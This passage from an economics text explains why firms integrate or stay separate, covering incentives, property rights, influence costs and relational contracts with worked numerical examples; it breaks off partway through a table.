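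Employees who submit ideas to a suggestion scheme can receive a far smaller share of the gains than entrepreneurs with comparable ideas can keep. A 1984 *Wall Street Journal* report, which Williamson quotes, described Eastman Kodak paying $3.6 million in awards for ideas that the company estimated had saved $16 million, so the employees received less than a quarter of the savings.

Some large companies have avoided the problem by investing in inventors' companies without buying them outright. In 1982, Ramtek, a maker of computer peripherals, wanted an advanced graphics machine, so it put $2 million into Digital Productions, a small company with a lead in the technology, and left it independent. General Motors bought only 11 per cent of the software company Teknowledge in 1984, explaining that a full purchase would destroy what made the company valuable. *Business Week* counted 140 arrangements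 of this kind in 1983, up from 30 in 1980.

These arguments work best when the seller owned and ran the business. Many firms already have salaried managers and scattered shareholders, so their managers' incentives are weak before anyone buys them. Williamson admits that this nearly restores the puzzle, since such firms could seemingly merge without weakening incentives further. He replies that salaries still follow reported profits after a delay, and that the buyer's managers will have more influence over those reports. Promotion may also start to favor people who get on with the rest of the company over those who bargain hard for their own unit. He concedes that these effects are more speculative and probably weaker.

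### An owner who knows too much to punish

Many customers will replace a subcontractor that delivers late and keeps raising its prices, even at considerable expense. Crémer observes that if a division has the same problems, the company will look into the causes and try to help. It can find out whether the situation is hopeless, since it can check a division's accounts more easily than an outside supplier's. Division managers know that failure will harm them less, so they are more willing to give in to staff demands or indulge in technical experiments.

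Crémer formalised this in "Arm's Length Relationships" (1995). As Crémer later summarised it, ability and effort both make a good result more likely, and in the first period the agent works partly to look able. A principal with another source of information about ability will recognise an able agent even after a bad result. The agent then has less need to demonstrate ability through results, and makes less effort.

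In a hypothetical example, an able upholsterer has a 90 per cent chance of delivering on time when working hard and a 60 per cent chance otherwise. Hard work costs the upholsterer 20, and keeping the business for another year is worth 100. Less able upholsterers fail much more often, so a customer who sees only the result does best to switch after a late delivery. Hard work therefore raises the able upholsterer's chance of staying by 30 percentage points, which is worth 30 and justifies the cost of 20.

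Now suppose the customer buys the workshop and, in half of all cases, can find out that an upholsterer who failed is able. It keeps anyone it knows to be able. The upholsterer's chance of staying is 95 per cent with hard work and 80 per cent without it. The difference is worth only 15 to the upholsterer, who therefore works less hard.

The owner in this example breaks no promise and takes nothing from anyone. Keeping a good upholsterer who has had bad luck is sensible, and being able to do so is valuable. But the owner would have done better still by committing in advance to dismiss anyone who failed. Once a failure has happened, both the owner and the upholsterer would rather forget that threat. Riordan's manager has a grievance to take to an arbiter, but here there is no injured party to insist on the original terms. If the owner did not own the workshop, it would not know that the upholsterer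 was good but unlucky, so its threat would be believable.

Dewatripont and Maskin (1995) reach a similar conclusion about contracts in general. Being able to observe more could not hurt parties who could commit never to renegotiate, because their contract could ignore the extra information. But when parties can renegotiate, they may learn the information too early and undo terms that were useful when they signed.

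Better information can also do harm when only the owner has it. Zhu (2019) studies a principal who privately observes signs of how hard an agent works, then makes reports that affect the agent's reward and that nobody else can verify. In this setting, better monitoring can make the agent less productive and leave the principal worse off.

Leniency also spreads within a firm. Williamson accepts that second chances make sense where a supplier and a customer would be costly to replace. An independent firm can be patient with such a supplier and drop an ordinary one at the first mistake. A company finds it hard to make the same distinction among its own staff, because they and their colleagues see dismissal as a judgement on merit and expect a fair hearing. Staff who are easier to replace, such as cleaners, therefore get the same hearing as engineers, and some people take advantage of it.

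An employer can also be too willing to end a relationship. Bostanci and Kambhampati (2022) model work in which past success makes later effort harder for the employee. The employer cannot commit to rehire an employee who has succeeded, so the employee has less reason to succeed. Under a one-period outsourcing contract, both sides agree from the start to part at the end, so success this year does not put next year's job at risk. This model supports Crémer's broader claim that the problem comes from decisions the principal has yet to make, whether kind or harsh.

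### Strong rewards for the wrong work

So far a weaker incentive has always meant a smaller surplus, because the illustrative model has only one kind of effort and an accurate measure of its result. In a 1991 model, Bengt Holmstrom and Paul Milgrom considered agents who have several tasks, some hard to measure. If the firm cares about the agent's whole contribution but can pay only for what it measures, a strong reward may do damage.

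In the version that Gibbons works through, an agent chooses two actions, *a*₁ and *a*₂, which cost *a*₁²/2 and *a*₂²/2. The true contribution is *f*₁*a*₁ + *f*₂*a*₂, and measured performance is *g*₁*a*₁ + *g*₂*a*₂, leaving luck aside. The agent receives a bonus rate *b* on measured performance, and the best rate is

*b*\* = (*f*₁*g*₁ + *f*₂*g*₂) / (*g*₁² + *g*₂²).

The rate should be high when the actions that raise the measure also create value. It should be low when they don't, or when a small real improvement changes the measure a lot.

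Suppose that *a*₁ is real work and *a*₂ is manipulating the figures. Only the work creates value, so *f*₁ = 1 and *f*₂ = 0, but both raise the measure equally, so *g*₁ = *g*₂ = 1. The formula gives a bonus rate of one half. If the firm pays the full rate of one, the manager does one unit of work and one unit of manipulation. The work is worth 1, the two efforts cost 0.5 each, and the surplus is zero. At half the rate, the work is worth 0.5, the efforts together cost 0.25, and the surplus rises to 0.25.

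Division managers at the food company H.J. Heinz received bonuses only if earnings rose from the previous year. They produced steady growth by shifting shipment dates and paying for services in advance, at some cost to the company. Sears paid the mechanics in its car repair shops based on the profit from repairs that customers authorised, and the mechanics talked customers into unnecessary repairs. Sears abolished the scheme in 1992, as California officials were preparing to close its repair business across the state.

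One badly measured task can justify weak incentives for everything a person does, because tasks compete for the person's attention. The formula above leaves this out. Holmstrom (1999), in *The Firm As A Subeconomy*, describes an agent with one task that is easy to measure and another whose measure the agent can inflate. An upholsterer, for example, might finish chairs, which anyone can count, and also look after quality, which is easier to fake. In this model, the cost of effort depends on the total across both tasks, and a stronger reward for the number of chairs only moves effort away from quality without increasing that total. The firm has to keep the reward for quality low to discourage faking, so it should keep the reward for quantity low too.

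### Whether weak incentives are a cost or the purpose

The multitask model applies to any agent, inside or outside a firm. It matters for the boundary of the firm because an independent business faces rewards that its customer did not design. An upholsterer who owns a workshop keeps all the profit from extra chairs, even if the furniture maker would prefer more attention to quality. If the furniture maker employed the upholsterer, it could reduce that reward.

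Holmstrom compares a firm to an island economy whose chief executive sets the rules of trade. The chief executive controls the firm's assets and so has the right to decide what contracts the people who work with them may have. This lets the firm balance rewards that would otherwise conflict. In one example, a company wants a single product from a worker employed by another company. It can pay only according to a measure that the worker can inflate, and it cannot see what else the worker's employer rewards. If the measure is easy enough to inflate, the company does better to stop buying the product and either do without it or buy the asset that makes it.

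Andersson's (2009) *Make-or-buy Decisions and the Manipulability of Performance Measures* summarises related work by Daron Acemoglu, Michael Kremer and Atif Mian, who argue that markets sometimes reward people too strongly for looking good, for example in teaching and in managing other people's money. A firm can weaken this incentive by having people work in teams, where outsiders cannot easily tell who contributed what.

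Williamson sees weak incentives mainly as a disadvantage of integration, since the firm would have preferred strong ones if it could have made them work. When letting managers keep the full profits leads to worn-out machines and disputed accounts, the firm turns to salaries and regular inspection. A salaried manager has less to gain from neglecting the machines and less to lose from how the accounts are kept, and accepts changes of plan more readily, but also has less reason to cut costs.

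Andersson compares the two views using a model where an agent can work or manipulate the measure of the work. An employed agent receives only what the contract pays, while an independent one also owns the proceeds. If the measure cannot be manipulated, both face the same incentive and ownership makes no difference. If it can, the independent agent always has the stronger incentive, but is not always the better choice. For example, when manipulation raises the measure as easily as work does, and the agent's risk aversion multiplied by the variance of the result equals 1, the employee keeps a third of each extra dollar and the independent agent keeps two-thirds. The two arrangements are still worth the same to the principal, because the independent agent bears more risk. With more risk than this, employment is better despite its weaker incentive.

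The choice also depends on what manipulation does to the real result. Andersson finds that if manipulation damages the result, the principal should prefer an independent agent, who owns the result and so bears the damage. If manipulation improves the result, that favours employment.

Firms can give employees strong incentives when their work is easy to measure. Gibbons cites Edward Lazear's study of a company that installs car windscreens, which moved its workers from salaries to piece rates. Output rose, partly because people worked harder and partly because the job now attracted and kept more productive workers. The manufacturer Lincoln Electric also pays piece rates, but about half of a worker's pay is a bonus based on a supervisor's judgement of qualities such as cooperation and dependability. The company could cheat on that bonus, but its workers evidently trust it not to. These cases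 suggest that the nature of the work often matters more than ownership, though Tenneco's failure to keep its oil explorers is evidence against this.

Both views can be right about different businesses, but they have different implications for the giant firm. An owner who weakened incentives only where this raised the joint gain would be applying selective intervention to pay, and could leave every other workshop on full profits. Deliberate weakening therefore explains why some activities belong inside a firm, but not why one firm should not own everything. Explaining that limit requires a reward or safeguard that an owner cannot reproduce, such as a believable promise of a bonus in Riordan's model or the threat of dismissal in Crémer's.

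Holmstrom sees the right to leave as a safeguard. Workers, suppliers and customers who can go elsewhere limit how far a chief executive can exploit them, and their outside offers give them a reason to improve what they do. A firm that absorbed every alternative would remove both this protection and this incentive. The value of leaving depends on what a person can take along. An upholsterer who has sold the machines can take little more than skill and a list of customers.

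## Ownership as the right to decide what the contract leaves open

An upholsterer who sells the machines can no longer threaten to leave with them. Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore built the property rights theory of the firm on this effect of ownership. Schmitz describes it as modern economic theory's leading answer to why some transactions take place inside firms. The theory implies that a merger can do harm even if the new owner keeps honest books and never carries out a threat.

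*The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (Grossman and Hart, 1986) starts from a gap in earlier work. Coase, Williamson, and Klein and colleagues had explained why trade between separate firms can go wrong, but not what changes when a self-interested owner sells the firm and becomes "an equally self-interested employee" of the buyer.

### Residual rights of control

Suppose a publisher orders a fixed number of copies of a book from a printer, and the book sells better than expected. The contract does not cover a second print run, so whoever owns the press decides whether to print one. Grossman and Hart call this power a residual right of control, the right to decide what happens to an asset in any situation the contract does not cover. They define ownership as holding these rights, and a firm as the assets it owns.

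By this definition, a firm's boundaries depend on which assets it owns, not on job titles or pay schemes. Many eighteenth-century shoemakers stopped sewing at home and went to work in factories. Even if they earned the same per shoe in both places, the factory firm was more integrated because it owned the machines.

It is hard for a buyer to replace ownership with a contract that lists every right it might need. In his Nobel lecture, *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, Hart (2017) illustrates this with a power plant next to a coal mine. A long-term contract can fix the quantity, quality and price of the coal. But coal can contain many impurities, and ten years later the one that matters may be ash, which the contract does not mention. High-ash coal is cheaper to dig but more expensive to burn. The mine's owner can legally supply it, and can demand a high price for switching to cleaner coal.

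If the plant's owner had bought the mine at the outset, they could order the mine's manager to dig the cleaner coal. But a manager who then thought of a better way to run the mine would need the plant owner's permission to try it, and the owner could ask for a share of the gain in return. If the manager owned the mine instead, they could carry out the idea and keep the gain. An employed manager can foresee this and so has less reason to look for new ideas.

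Hart and Moore (1990), in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, narrow ownership to the right to exclude others from an asset. A furniture maker that owns a workshop can dismiss the upholsterer and keep the machines. If it only buys from the workshop, it can't stop dealing with the upholsterer without also losing the rest of the staff and the machines. Control over assets therefore brings some control over people, because workers who need a machine have a reason to please whoever decides who may use it.

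### What ownership does to investment

In the formal model, the parties first decide who owns what. Each then invests in the relationship in ways that no contract can cover, because the investment is too complex to describe or a court could not verify it. Later they discover what the contract left out, and they bargain over what to do and how to divide the proceeds. The model assumes that bargaining takes no time or money and that both sides know all the facts, so they always agree on the best plan. Ownership matters only because it determines what each side would get if the talks failed.

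In an example with invented numbers, an upholsterer puts effort *i* into learning to cover one furniture maker's chairs. The effort costs the upholsterer *i*²/2 and adds *i* to the joint value of the two businesses. The ideal effort is 1, which gives a surplus of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

An upholsterer who owns the machines can realise half of the added value alone, by serving other customers. The two sides need each other for the remaining half and split it evenly. The upholsterer therefore receives *i*/2 + *i*/4, or 0.75*i*, and chooses an effort of 0.75. The surplus is 0.75 − 0.281 = 0.469.

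If the furniture maker owns the machines, the upholsterer can earn nothing alone and receives only half of the added value. Effort falls to 0.5 and the surplus to 0.375.

The furniture maker can also invest, for example by designing chairs that suit the workshop's methods. An effort of *j* costs *j*²/2 and adds *kj* to joint value, so *k* measures how productive the furniture maker's effort is compared with the upholsterer's. By the same reasoning, the furniture maker chooses an effort of 0.75*k* with the machines, for a surplus of 0.469*k*², and 0.5*k* without them, for a surplus of 0.375*k*².

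| Productivity of the furniture maker's effort (*k*) | Total surplus if the upholsterer owns the machines | Total surplus if the furniture maker owns them | Ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.563 | 0.492 | 0.625 |
| 1 | 0.844 | 0.844 | 1.000 |
| 2 | 1.969 | 2.250 | 2.500 |

Selling the machines to the furniture maker changes the total by 0.094 × (*k*² − 1). The furniture maker should therefore buy them if its investment matters more than the upholsterer's (*k* above 1), and should not if it matters less.

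Even a merger that is worthwhile overall weakens the seller's incentive to invest. When *k* is 2, the sale raises the furniture maker's effort from 1 to 1.5, which adds 0.375 in value, but lowers the upholsterer's from 0.75 to 0.5, which loses 0.094. Integration shifts some of the underinvestment from the buyer to the seller, and both efforts remain below their ideal levels of 2 and 1.

Nobody in this example cheats, and bureaucracy causes no delays. The furniture maker never replaces the upholsterer, because the two always reach an agreement. Grossman and Hart stress that each manager in their model gives 50 per cent weight to an outcome that never occurs.

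The furniture maker might promise to bargain as though the upholsterer still owned the machines. To make that promise binding, it would have to list the powers it was giving up, but residual rights are by definition those nobody could list in advance. Grossman and Hart conclude that an owner cannot commit to selective intervention. Replication fails for the same reason, since the old price and pay scheme do not restore the upholsterer's old fallback.

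A contract that covered the investments themselves would remove the problem. Hart notes that a mine could pay a power plant in advance to locate next door, to compensate it for the bargaining power the mine will have later. The theory applies only to investments that are harder to specify in a contract, such as installing a boiler that burns that mine's coal efficiently.

Owners can also invest too much. In Grossman and Hart's general model, an owner who could use both firms' assets solely for their own benefit if talks failed invests partly to prepare for that outcome. Hart and Moore rule this out by assuming that an investment always pays more when the investor has access to more people and assets. Under that assumption, every pattern of ownership leads to too little investment.

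### Who should own what

The person with the most important investment is not always the best owner. Hart and Moore imagine a yacht with a chef, a skipper and a tycoon who is the only possible customer. For a cost of 100, the chef can learn a cuisine that is worth 240 to the tycoon. Anyone could replace the skipper. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef needs agreement from both the skipper and the tycoon, expects a third of the 240, or 80, and does not learn the cuisine. If either the chef or the tycoon owns the yacht, the two can split the 240 without the skipper, so the chef gets 120 and learns the cuisine.

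Now suppose the skipper can also add 240 at a cost of 100, by learning the islands' history and planning better trips. If the chef owns the yacht, the skipper expects only 80 and won't invest, and the chef likewise won't invest if the skipper owns it. If the tycoon owns it, both invest, even though the tycoon makes no investment. The chef and the skipper would have to bargain with the tycoon anyway, because the tycoon is indispensable, so making the tycoon the owner doesn't add another party to the bargaining.

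An indispensable upholsterer should keep the machines for a similar reason. If nobody else could do the work, the machines would give the furniture maker no fallback, and it would choose an effort of 0.5*k* whether or not it owned them. Selling them to the furniture maker would only reduce the upholsterer's effort, so the sale would do harm however large *k* was. Grossman and Hart give the example of a client who buys a law firm with a single lawyer and finds the lawyer no easier to command than before.

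Assets that are useless without each other, such as the oil well in the desert and its pipeline, should have one owner. If the chef owned the yacht's galley and the skipper owned its hull, the tycoon would have to bargain with both of them. Giving the chef the hull as well would spare the tycoon one negotiation and strengthen the chef's position. It would not weaken the skipper's position, because the skipper already needed the chef's consent to use the galley.

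Assets that are no more productive together than apart should have separate owners, and this applies to the giant firm. An owner who bought hundreds of unrelated businesses would be in the same position as the skipper who owns the yacht. Everyone would need the owner's agreement, even though the owner's contribution would be easy to replace. The people running the businesses would expect to give up part of the return on their efforts, so they would put in less effort, even if the owner never interfered.

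### A test on insurance agents

Grossman and Hart apply their theory to American insurance, where the important asset is the list of clients. Some agents own their lists and can move a client to another insurer. In other cases the insurer owns the list and keeps the clients when an agent leaves.

An agent who chooses policies carefully and handles claims quickly makes clients more likely to renew. Insurers reward this work through commissions on renewals. But an insurer can later raise its prices or cut its service in a region, and the clients may leave before the agent has earned those commissions. An agent who owns the client list can move the clients to another insurer. The theory therefore predicts that agents will own the list where renewals depend heavily on their work.

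Renewals depend less on the agent in life insurance, where policies often run for decades. Agents who owned their lists brought in about 12 per cent of life insurance premiums, compared with about 65 per cent in property and casualty insurance, which covers risks such as fire and car accidents. This fits the prediction, but the two kinds of insurance differ in other ways, and Grossman and Hart do not directly measure agents' effort. The economist Howard Marvel had offered another explanation, in which insurers that advertise heavily want exclusive agents so that the clients they attract do not end up with a cheaper rival.

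### Whether contracts have to be incomplete

The upholsterer in the example cannot describe future jobs well enough to put them in a contract, but can calculate exactly what an hour of effort will earn under either owner. Maskin and Tirole (1999), in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, argue that these assumptions are inconsistent, because people who can forecast their payoffs can write a contract about payoffs and fill in the physical details later.

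For instance, perhaps nobody knows what chair covers hotels will want in five years, but the two firms may know that some job will be worth about 100 to the furniture maker and cost the upholsterer about 60. They can agree today on how they will choose and price such a job, and name the fabric when the time comes. A court cannot observe the true values and costs, so the contract has to set up a procedure of claims and proposals in which each side does best by telling the truth.

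Maskin and Tirole prove that procedures of this kind exist for most models in the literature, provided the parties can commit not to renegotiate. If they can't, the result still holds for the usual models as long as the parties are at least slightly risk-averse. The parties are then no worse off for being unable to describe the future, so the theory no longer explains why contracts are incomplete.

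Hart and Moore replied in *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts* (1999) with a model intended to give the idea a rigorous basis. Maskin and Tirole list it among a few studies of special settings with so many constraints that even the best complete contract looks incomplete. In some of these settings, the best contract is no contract. Fully rational parties can therefore end up with incomplete contracts, but economists have shown this only for particular cases.

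The two sides disagree more about the theory's foundations than about its conclusions. Maskin and Tirole accept that the costs of writing contracts matter in practice. Maskin (2002), in *On indescribable contingencies and incomplete contracts*, calls the literature's insights into ownership valuable but rejects some of the reasoning behind them, and Tirole (1999) suggests that a theory of complete contracts might also explain ownership and authority. A natural defence of Grossman and Hart is that people are less rational than either side assumes. A manager may know from experience that a dependent supplier will be pushed into worse terms, but be unable to design an elaborate procedure to prevent it. However, this defence gives up the precise calculation of investments that made the theory attractive to economists.

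### Control of assets or control of management

Michael Riordan objected to defining integration by who owns the assets. His model of manipulated accounts defines it by who runs a business's management controls. Crémer illustrates the dispute with a firm that buys the raw materials, hires the labour and rents the equipment used in a supplier's production process. The supplier still owns the equipment, so Grossman and Hart would call the two firms separate. Riordan would call them integrated, because the buyer manages the whole process.

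The definition matters because it changes the predicted drawbacks of a merger. If Riordan is right, an upholsterer who kept the machines but let the furniture maker run the accounts would lose the incentive to work hard, whereas under Grossman and Hart's definition the upholsterer would keep the fallback that ownership provides. Grossman and Hart partly reconcile the two views in a footnote, suggesting that the right to audit a business may itself be a residual right, in which case buying the assets also brings better information.

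Firms can also obtain control by contract. Holmstrom and Roberts describe "contractual assets", such as exclusive dealing agreements and licences, which give a firm bargaining power much as ownership does. Nucor, an American steelmaker, decided to buy all its scrap metal from a single independent company. The arrangement relied on open books, a cost-based price formula and about six months' notice before either side could leave. The two companies had worked together smoothly for more than a decade, although each depended heavily on the other. A theory based only on who owns the physical assets would leave out much of what protects the two companies.

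*Markets, Contracts, or Firms?* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2025) suggests that control over assets and control over people work best together. Its model assumes that the parties can write contracts about investments and control, but not about the final production decision, and that bargaining wastes part of the gain. Under these assumptions, a furniture maker with the right to direct an upholsterer's work is protected only if it also owns the machines. An upholsterer who owns the machines is protected from interference only if the furniture maker cannot misuse the upholsterer's time.

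To see how wasteful bargaining affects the choice, suppose the upholsterer can do an ordinary job worth 70 to the workshop or a special job for the furniture maker, worth 100 in eight months out of ten and 40 in the other two. Haggling destroys a third of any gain from changing plans. If the firms are separate, the upholsterer prefers the ordinary job, so the furniture maker has to bargain for the special one in eight months, and the two lose 10 of the 30 gain each time. If the firms merge and the furniture maker has full control, it prefers the special job, so the upholsterer has to bargain for the ordinary one in the other two months, with the same loss each time. The average monthly loss is 8 for separate firms and 2 for the merged firm.

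If the special job were worth 100 in only two months out of ten, the losses would be reversed. The merger again causes a loss without anyone acting maliciously, but here the loss comes from haggling over the work rather than from weaker investment. Ellingsen and Miettinen also consider competition, which Grossman, Hart and Moore leave out. A furniture maker with two independent workshops to choose from avoids the haggling, but somebody has to pay for a second set of machines, which is worthwhile only if the machines are cheap enough.

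### Large companies and decisions without bargaining

The upholsterer and the furniture maker each own a business, run it and make its key investments. In the working paper version of *A Theory of Firm Scope*, Hart and Holmstrom (2008) acknowledge that the theory fits such firms better than large companies. When two large companies merge, their chief executives often own little of either company before or after the deal. In the theory, individuals make the investments, but in practice large companies make many of them as organisations. The theory also leaves out hierarchy and delegation, since everyone meets and bargains.

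Hart and Moore had already answered part of this complaint by adding employees who own nothing. When their boss buys a second business, these employees have more reason to invest in their skills, because one person can now give them access to both sets of assets. Employees of the acquired business may gain or lose, since their old boss no longer controls the assets they need. With this addition, the theory covers employees as well as owners, but they all still bargain over everything.

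The published version, Hart and Holmstrom (2010), drops the assumption that firms settle their conflicts by bargaining and paying each other. Hart and Holmstrom observe that a firm rarely asks a competitor for money in return for not making an aggressive move, though they admit they have no direct evidence on how common such payments are.

Hart and Holmstrom argue that people judge an outcome against the best one they think their contract entitles them to. Those who get less feel aggrieved and do their jobs half-heartedly, which Hart and Holmstrom call shading. A contract that leaves more open gives people more to feel aggrieved about. Bargaining over everything afterwards therefore leads to more shading, so whoever has the right to make a decision often just makes it.

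In their model, two units adopt a common technology only if both agree. The decision affects each unit's profit, which goes to whoever controls the unit, and its manager's job satisfaction, which nobody can transfer. Managers like independence and familiar technology, so adopting the common one never makes their jobs more satisfying.

If the units are separate firms, each manager considers the profit and job satisfaction in their own unit and ignores the other unit. If an outside professional runs both, they consider both units' profits but ignore the managers' satisfaction. Two invented cases, which leave out shading, show how each arrangement can go wrong.

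| | Change in profit | Change in job satisfaction | Joint gain | Separate firms | Merged firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | Unit A +10, unit B +1 | Unit A −2, unit B −3 | +6 | B refuses | Adopts |
| Case 2 | Unit A +4, unit B +1 | Unit A −5, unit B −3 | −3 | Both refuse | Adopts |

In the first case, the separate firms miss a joint gain of 6 because unit B would lose 2. In the second, the merged firm adopts the technology because profits rise by 5, even though the managers lose 8. The managers' ability to shade reduces this error, because a boss who depends on their work has to give some weight to what they want.

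Hart and Holmstrom illustrate the model with the network equipment maker Cisco, whose operating system dominated its industry in the 1990s. StrataCom led in a new transmission technology, and the two firms first tried to coordinate their products as separate companies. This apparently did not work, and Cisco bought StrataCom. The purchase fits the claim that separate firms coordinate too little, but it provides little evidence about whether merged firms coordinate too much.

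Shading also makes it more believable when a boss promises to let a unit's manager make decisions. Hart and Holmstrom assume that the manager would see a reversal as a broken promise and shade more than if the boss had never delegated. The boss will therefore overrule the manager only when a great deal is at stake. This resembles selective intervention, except that the boss weighs profit against the shading an angry manager would do. A unit can still lose its independence even when its people value that independence more than the firm gains by taking it away.

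## Why even a well-meaning head office interferes

In most of these explanations the owner wants something for itself, such as a larger share of the gain or a stronger bargaining position. Suppose instead that the head office of the merged furniture firm is honest and competent, and cares only about the joint profit of its divisions. Paul Milgrom and John Roberts argue that even this head office can't step in only when doing so helps, because the people under it will work to make it step in.

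Milgrom and Roberts (1990), in *Perspectives on Positive Political Economy*, accept that people with authority often misuse it. Managers may meddle because managing is their job, favour a protégé, or take bribes. Wiser and more honest managers would reduce these losses, but employees will spend time trying to get what they want from even an honest manager. Influence costs are the effort employees put into swaying decisions, the harm from the resulting decisions, and the harm from the safeguards firms adopt against lobbying.

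### Two campaigns for one budget

Suppose the heads of the firm's upholstery workshop and frame shop both want its budget for new machines. Each is equally likely to have the better use for it. Giving the whole budget to the better use would add 15 more to the firm's profit than splitting it evenly. Winning the whole budget is worth 40 to either head, in pay, staff and standing.

Each head can campaign by presenting flattering forecasts and lunching with the finance director. This takes the head away from other work, which costs the firm 12 and lowers the head's bonus by the same amount. If both heads campaign, or neither does, head office can still tell which use is better, so each has a 50 per cent chance of winning. A head who campaigns alone wins 90 per cent of the time.

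| | Expected gain if the other head does not campaign | Expected gain if the other head campaigns |
|---|---|---|
| Do not campaign | 20 | 4 |
| Campaign | 24 | 8 |

Each head gains 4 by campaigning, whatever the other does, so both campaign. Together they use up 24 to influence a decision that adds only 15, so the firm would have been 9 better off with an even split. The heads lose too, since each ends up with 8 instead of 20.

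The waste is large because the heads compete for the whole 40, while the firm gains only the difference between the better use and an even split. The waste does not always exceed the gain. If the better use added 30, the firm would come out 6 ahead despite the campaigns.

Economists had already described this kind of waste in government, where firms spend money competing for tariffs and monopoly licences. Milgrom and Roberts think it happens wherever somebody has discretion over things other people want, and that some of those economists were mistaken to treat it as peculiar to the state.

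### Why head office can't ignore lobbying

The campaigns in the example do not fool anybody. *An Influence-Cost Model of Firm Boundaries and Organizational Practices* (Powell, 2012) explains why people lobby anyway. A head office that expects every division to exaggerate will mark every proposal down. An honest proposal gets the same markdown and looks worse than the facts warrant, so every division head exaggerates to avoid being undervalued.

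In Powell's model, two managers disagree about two decisions, and either can tilt the evidence on which both rely. The effort that a manager puts into tilting it is

*λ* = *N* × *α* × *Δ* × *φ*,

where *N* is the number of decisions the other manager controls, *α* is how much this manager cares about them, *Δ* is how far apart the two managers' preferred decisions are, and *φ* is the weight, between 0 and 1, that a sensible decision-maker gives to the evidence. Good evidence attracts more lobbying than bad evidence, because it has more effect on the decision. The effort costs *λ*²/2.

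Suppose *α* = 1, *Δ* = 2 and *φ* = 0.5 for both managers. If one of them controls both decisions, the other lobbies at a level of 2, which costs 2. If each controls one decision, as in separate firms, each lobbies at a level of 1, and the total cost is 1. Separation reduces lobbying in this model but does not end it. Independent firms also lobby each other, for instance over delivery slots or first pick of the best batches.

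Even if head office promises to ignore or punish all lobbying, it will still find some interventions worth making once it knows the facts. Milgrom and Roberts assume that firms make such promises wherever they can. A firm might also promise to promote its most productive worker, to encourage everyone to work hard. By the time the job falls vacant, that work is already done, and the firm does better to promote whoever has the best training for the new post. Workers expect this, so they spend time on their credentials that they could have spent on their present jobs.

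The furniture firm would have the same trouble keeping a promise to split every budget evenly. If the workshop had an excellent use for all the money, refusing to provide it would be foolish. As Crémer points out, the owner remains involved. Good intentions are part of the problem here, because a head office that cares about joint profit will listen to a good case, which gives the divisions a reason to prepare one.

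Head office also cannot stop listening, since the people who want something from it are often the only ones who know the facts. Milgrom and Roberts compare it to the US Congress, which has to ask the armed forces what they need. Congress knows that rivalry between the services and individual ambition influence the answers, but it cannot separate these from real concerns about security. Some of its decisions will therefore rest on wrong information. Managers can also lobby through caution, by turning down risky but profitable investments because a failure would look bad to their superiors.

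Milgrom and Roberts think something like this happened at Tenneco, which failed to keep its newly bought oil explorers on special terms. Staff in other divisions may have wanted the same terms, which would have made each exception more expensive for Tenneco. Or its executives may have believed they could safely cut the explorers' pay. The known facts fit either account. In both, Tenneco's executives could decide the explorers' pay only because Tenneco had bought the company.

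### Honest reports or hard work

Influence costs arise from wasted effort, but a head office that depends on its managers for information has a problem even when no effort is wasted. Friebel and Raith (2006), in *Resource Allocation and Firm Scope*, assume that division managers don't want to build empires, spend no time lobbying, and care only about earning money and avoiding effort. They also assume that head office is unbiased and tries to move scarce resources to the division that can use them best.

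The numbers in this example are invented, but the structure is Friebel and Raith's. Each division has a design team. The division cannot rent its team to another firm, but head office can move the team to another division. An ordinary project earns 11 with one team and 18 with two, while a good project earns 22 with one and 36 with two. A project without a team earns nothing. If managers work hard, half of all projects are good.

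When only one of the two projects is good, head office should give it both teams, which earns 36 instead of 33. This happens half the time, so merging adds 1.5 on average. But only the managers know how good their projects are. A manager with an ordinary project can expect these profits:

| Manager's report | Own division | Other division | Whole firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Ordinary" | 5.5 | 23.5 | 29.0 |
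| "Good" | 14.5 | 11.0 | 25.5 |

If managers are paid only on their own division's profit, they will exaggerate how good their project is. They will be honest only if, for every dollar of reward tied to that profit, head office ties at least 72 cents to the other division's profit. But this also means managers lose less by having an ordinary project, because the other division does better when it gets both teams. They then have less reason to look for a good project.

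Suppose managers will work hard only if a good project brings them 4 more in expected pay than an ordinary one. An independent firm can arrange this with average pay of 6. The merged firm must pay each manager about 8.2, so its wage bill rises by 4.4, which is more than the 1.5 it gains from moving the teams. If a difference of 1 were enough, the extra pay would be only 1.1 and the merger would be worthwhile. If the extra pay is too high, the firm can offer flat salaries instead, but then its managers will be honest without working hard.

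Head office's authority alone does no harm here. If head office could see the projects' quality, average pay would fall to 2.9, because competing for the teams makes a good project more valuable to its manager. Putting a division manager in charge would be worse, since that manager would hear about the other project before deciding where the teams go.

Friebel and Raith offer this as a simple answer to the selective intervention puzzle. Their answer relies heavily on the assumption that pay can depend on results but not on what managers report. If the firm could pay managers directly for admitting that a project was ordinary, the merged firm's wage bill would be no higher than that of separate firms, and merging would always be better. Such contracts are rare, but Friebel and Raith do little to explain why.

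### When a promise holds

When courts won't enforce head office's promises, the main remedy is a relational contract, which head office keeps because it will need people's trust later. Economists can say fairly precisely when such a contract works.

Let *B* be what someone gains at once by breaking a promise. Let *V* be what the relationship is worth each year, over and above what the parties would have after a breach, and let *r* be the yearly interest rate. The promise holds only if

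*B* ≤ *V* / *r*.

The right-hand side is the present value of receiving *V* every year from now on. Suppose the furniture maker owes the workshop's manager a bonus of 60, and the manager's continued trust is worth 8 a year. At an interest rate of 10 per cent, that trust is worth 80 today, so the furniture maker pays. At 20 per cent it is worth only 40, and the furniture maker keeps the money. A real chance that the workshop will close soon has much the same effect as a higher interest rate.

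MacLeod and Malcomson (1989) had already shown that an informal contract can last only if continuing it creates enough surplus over what the parties could jointly get without it. Since both sides may be tempted to break the contract, the surplus must be large enough to cover the sum of their temptations. How the surplus is divided does not matter, because a fixed payment can shift it from one side to the other.

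Baker and colleagues use this condition to compare promises inside a firm with promises between firms. If the furniture maker owns the workshop, it already owns the chair covers, so it saves the whole bonus by breaking its promise. If the workshop is independent, the furniture maker still has to buy the covers, so it saves only the difference between the promised price and the price it could negotiate. But an independent workshop can sell elsewhere, so a change in the outside price can tempt either side to abandon the agreement.

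For example, suppose an excellent batch of covers is worth 120 to the furniture maker and an ordinary one 80, and the furniture maker promises 40 extra for an excellent one. If the two sides haggle, they settle on a price halfway between what the batch is worth to the furniture maker and what another customer would pay. The table shows the two sides' combined temptation, and how much the relationship must be worth to overcome it at 10 per cent interest.

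| | Combined temptation | Yearly value needed |
|---|---|---|
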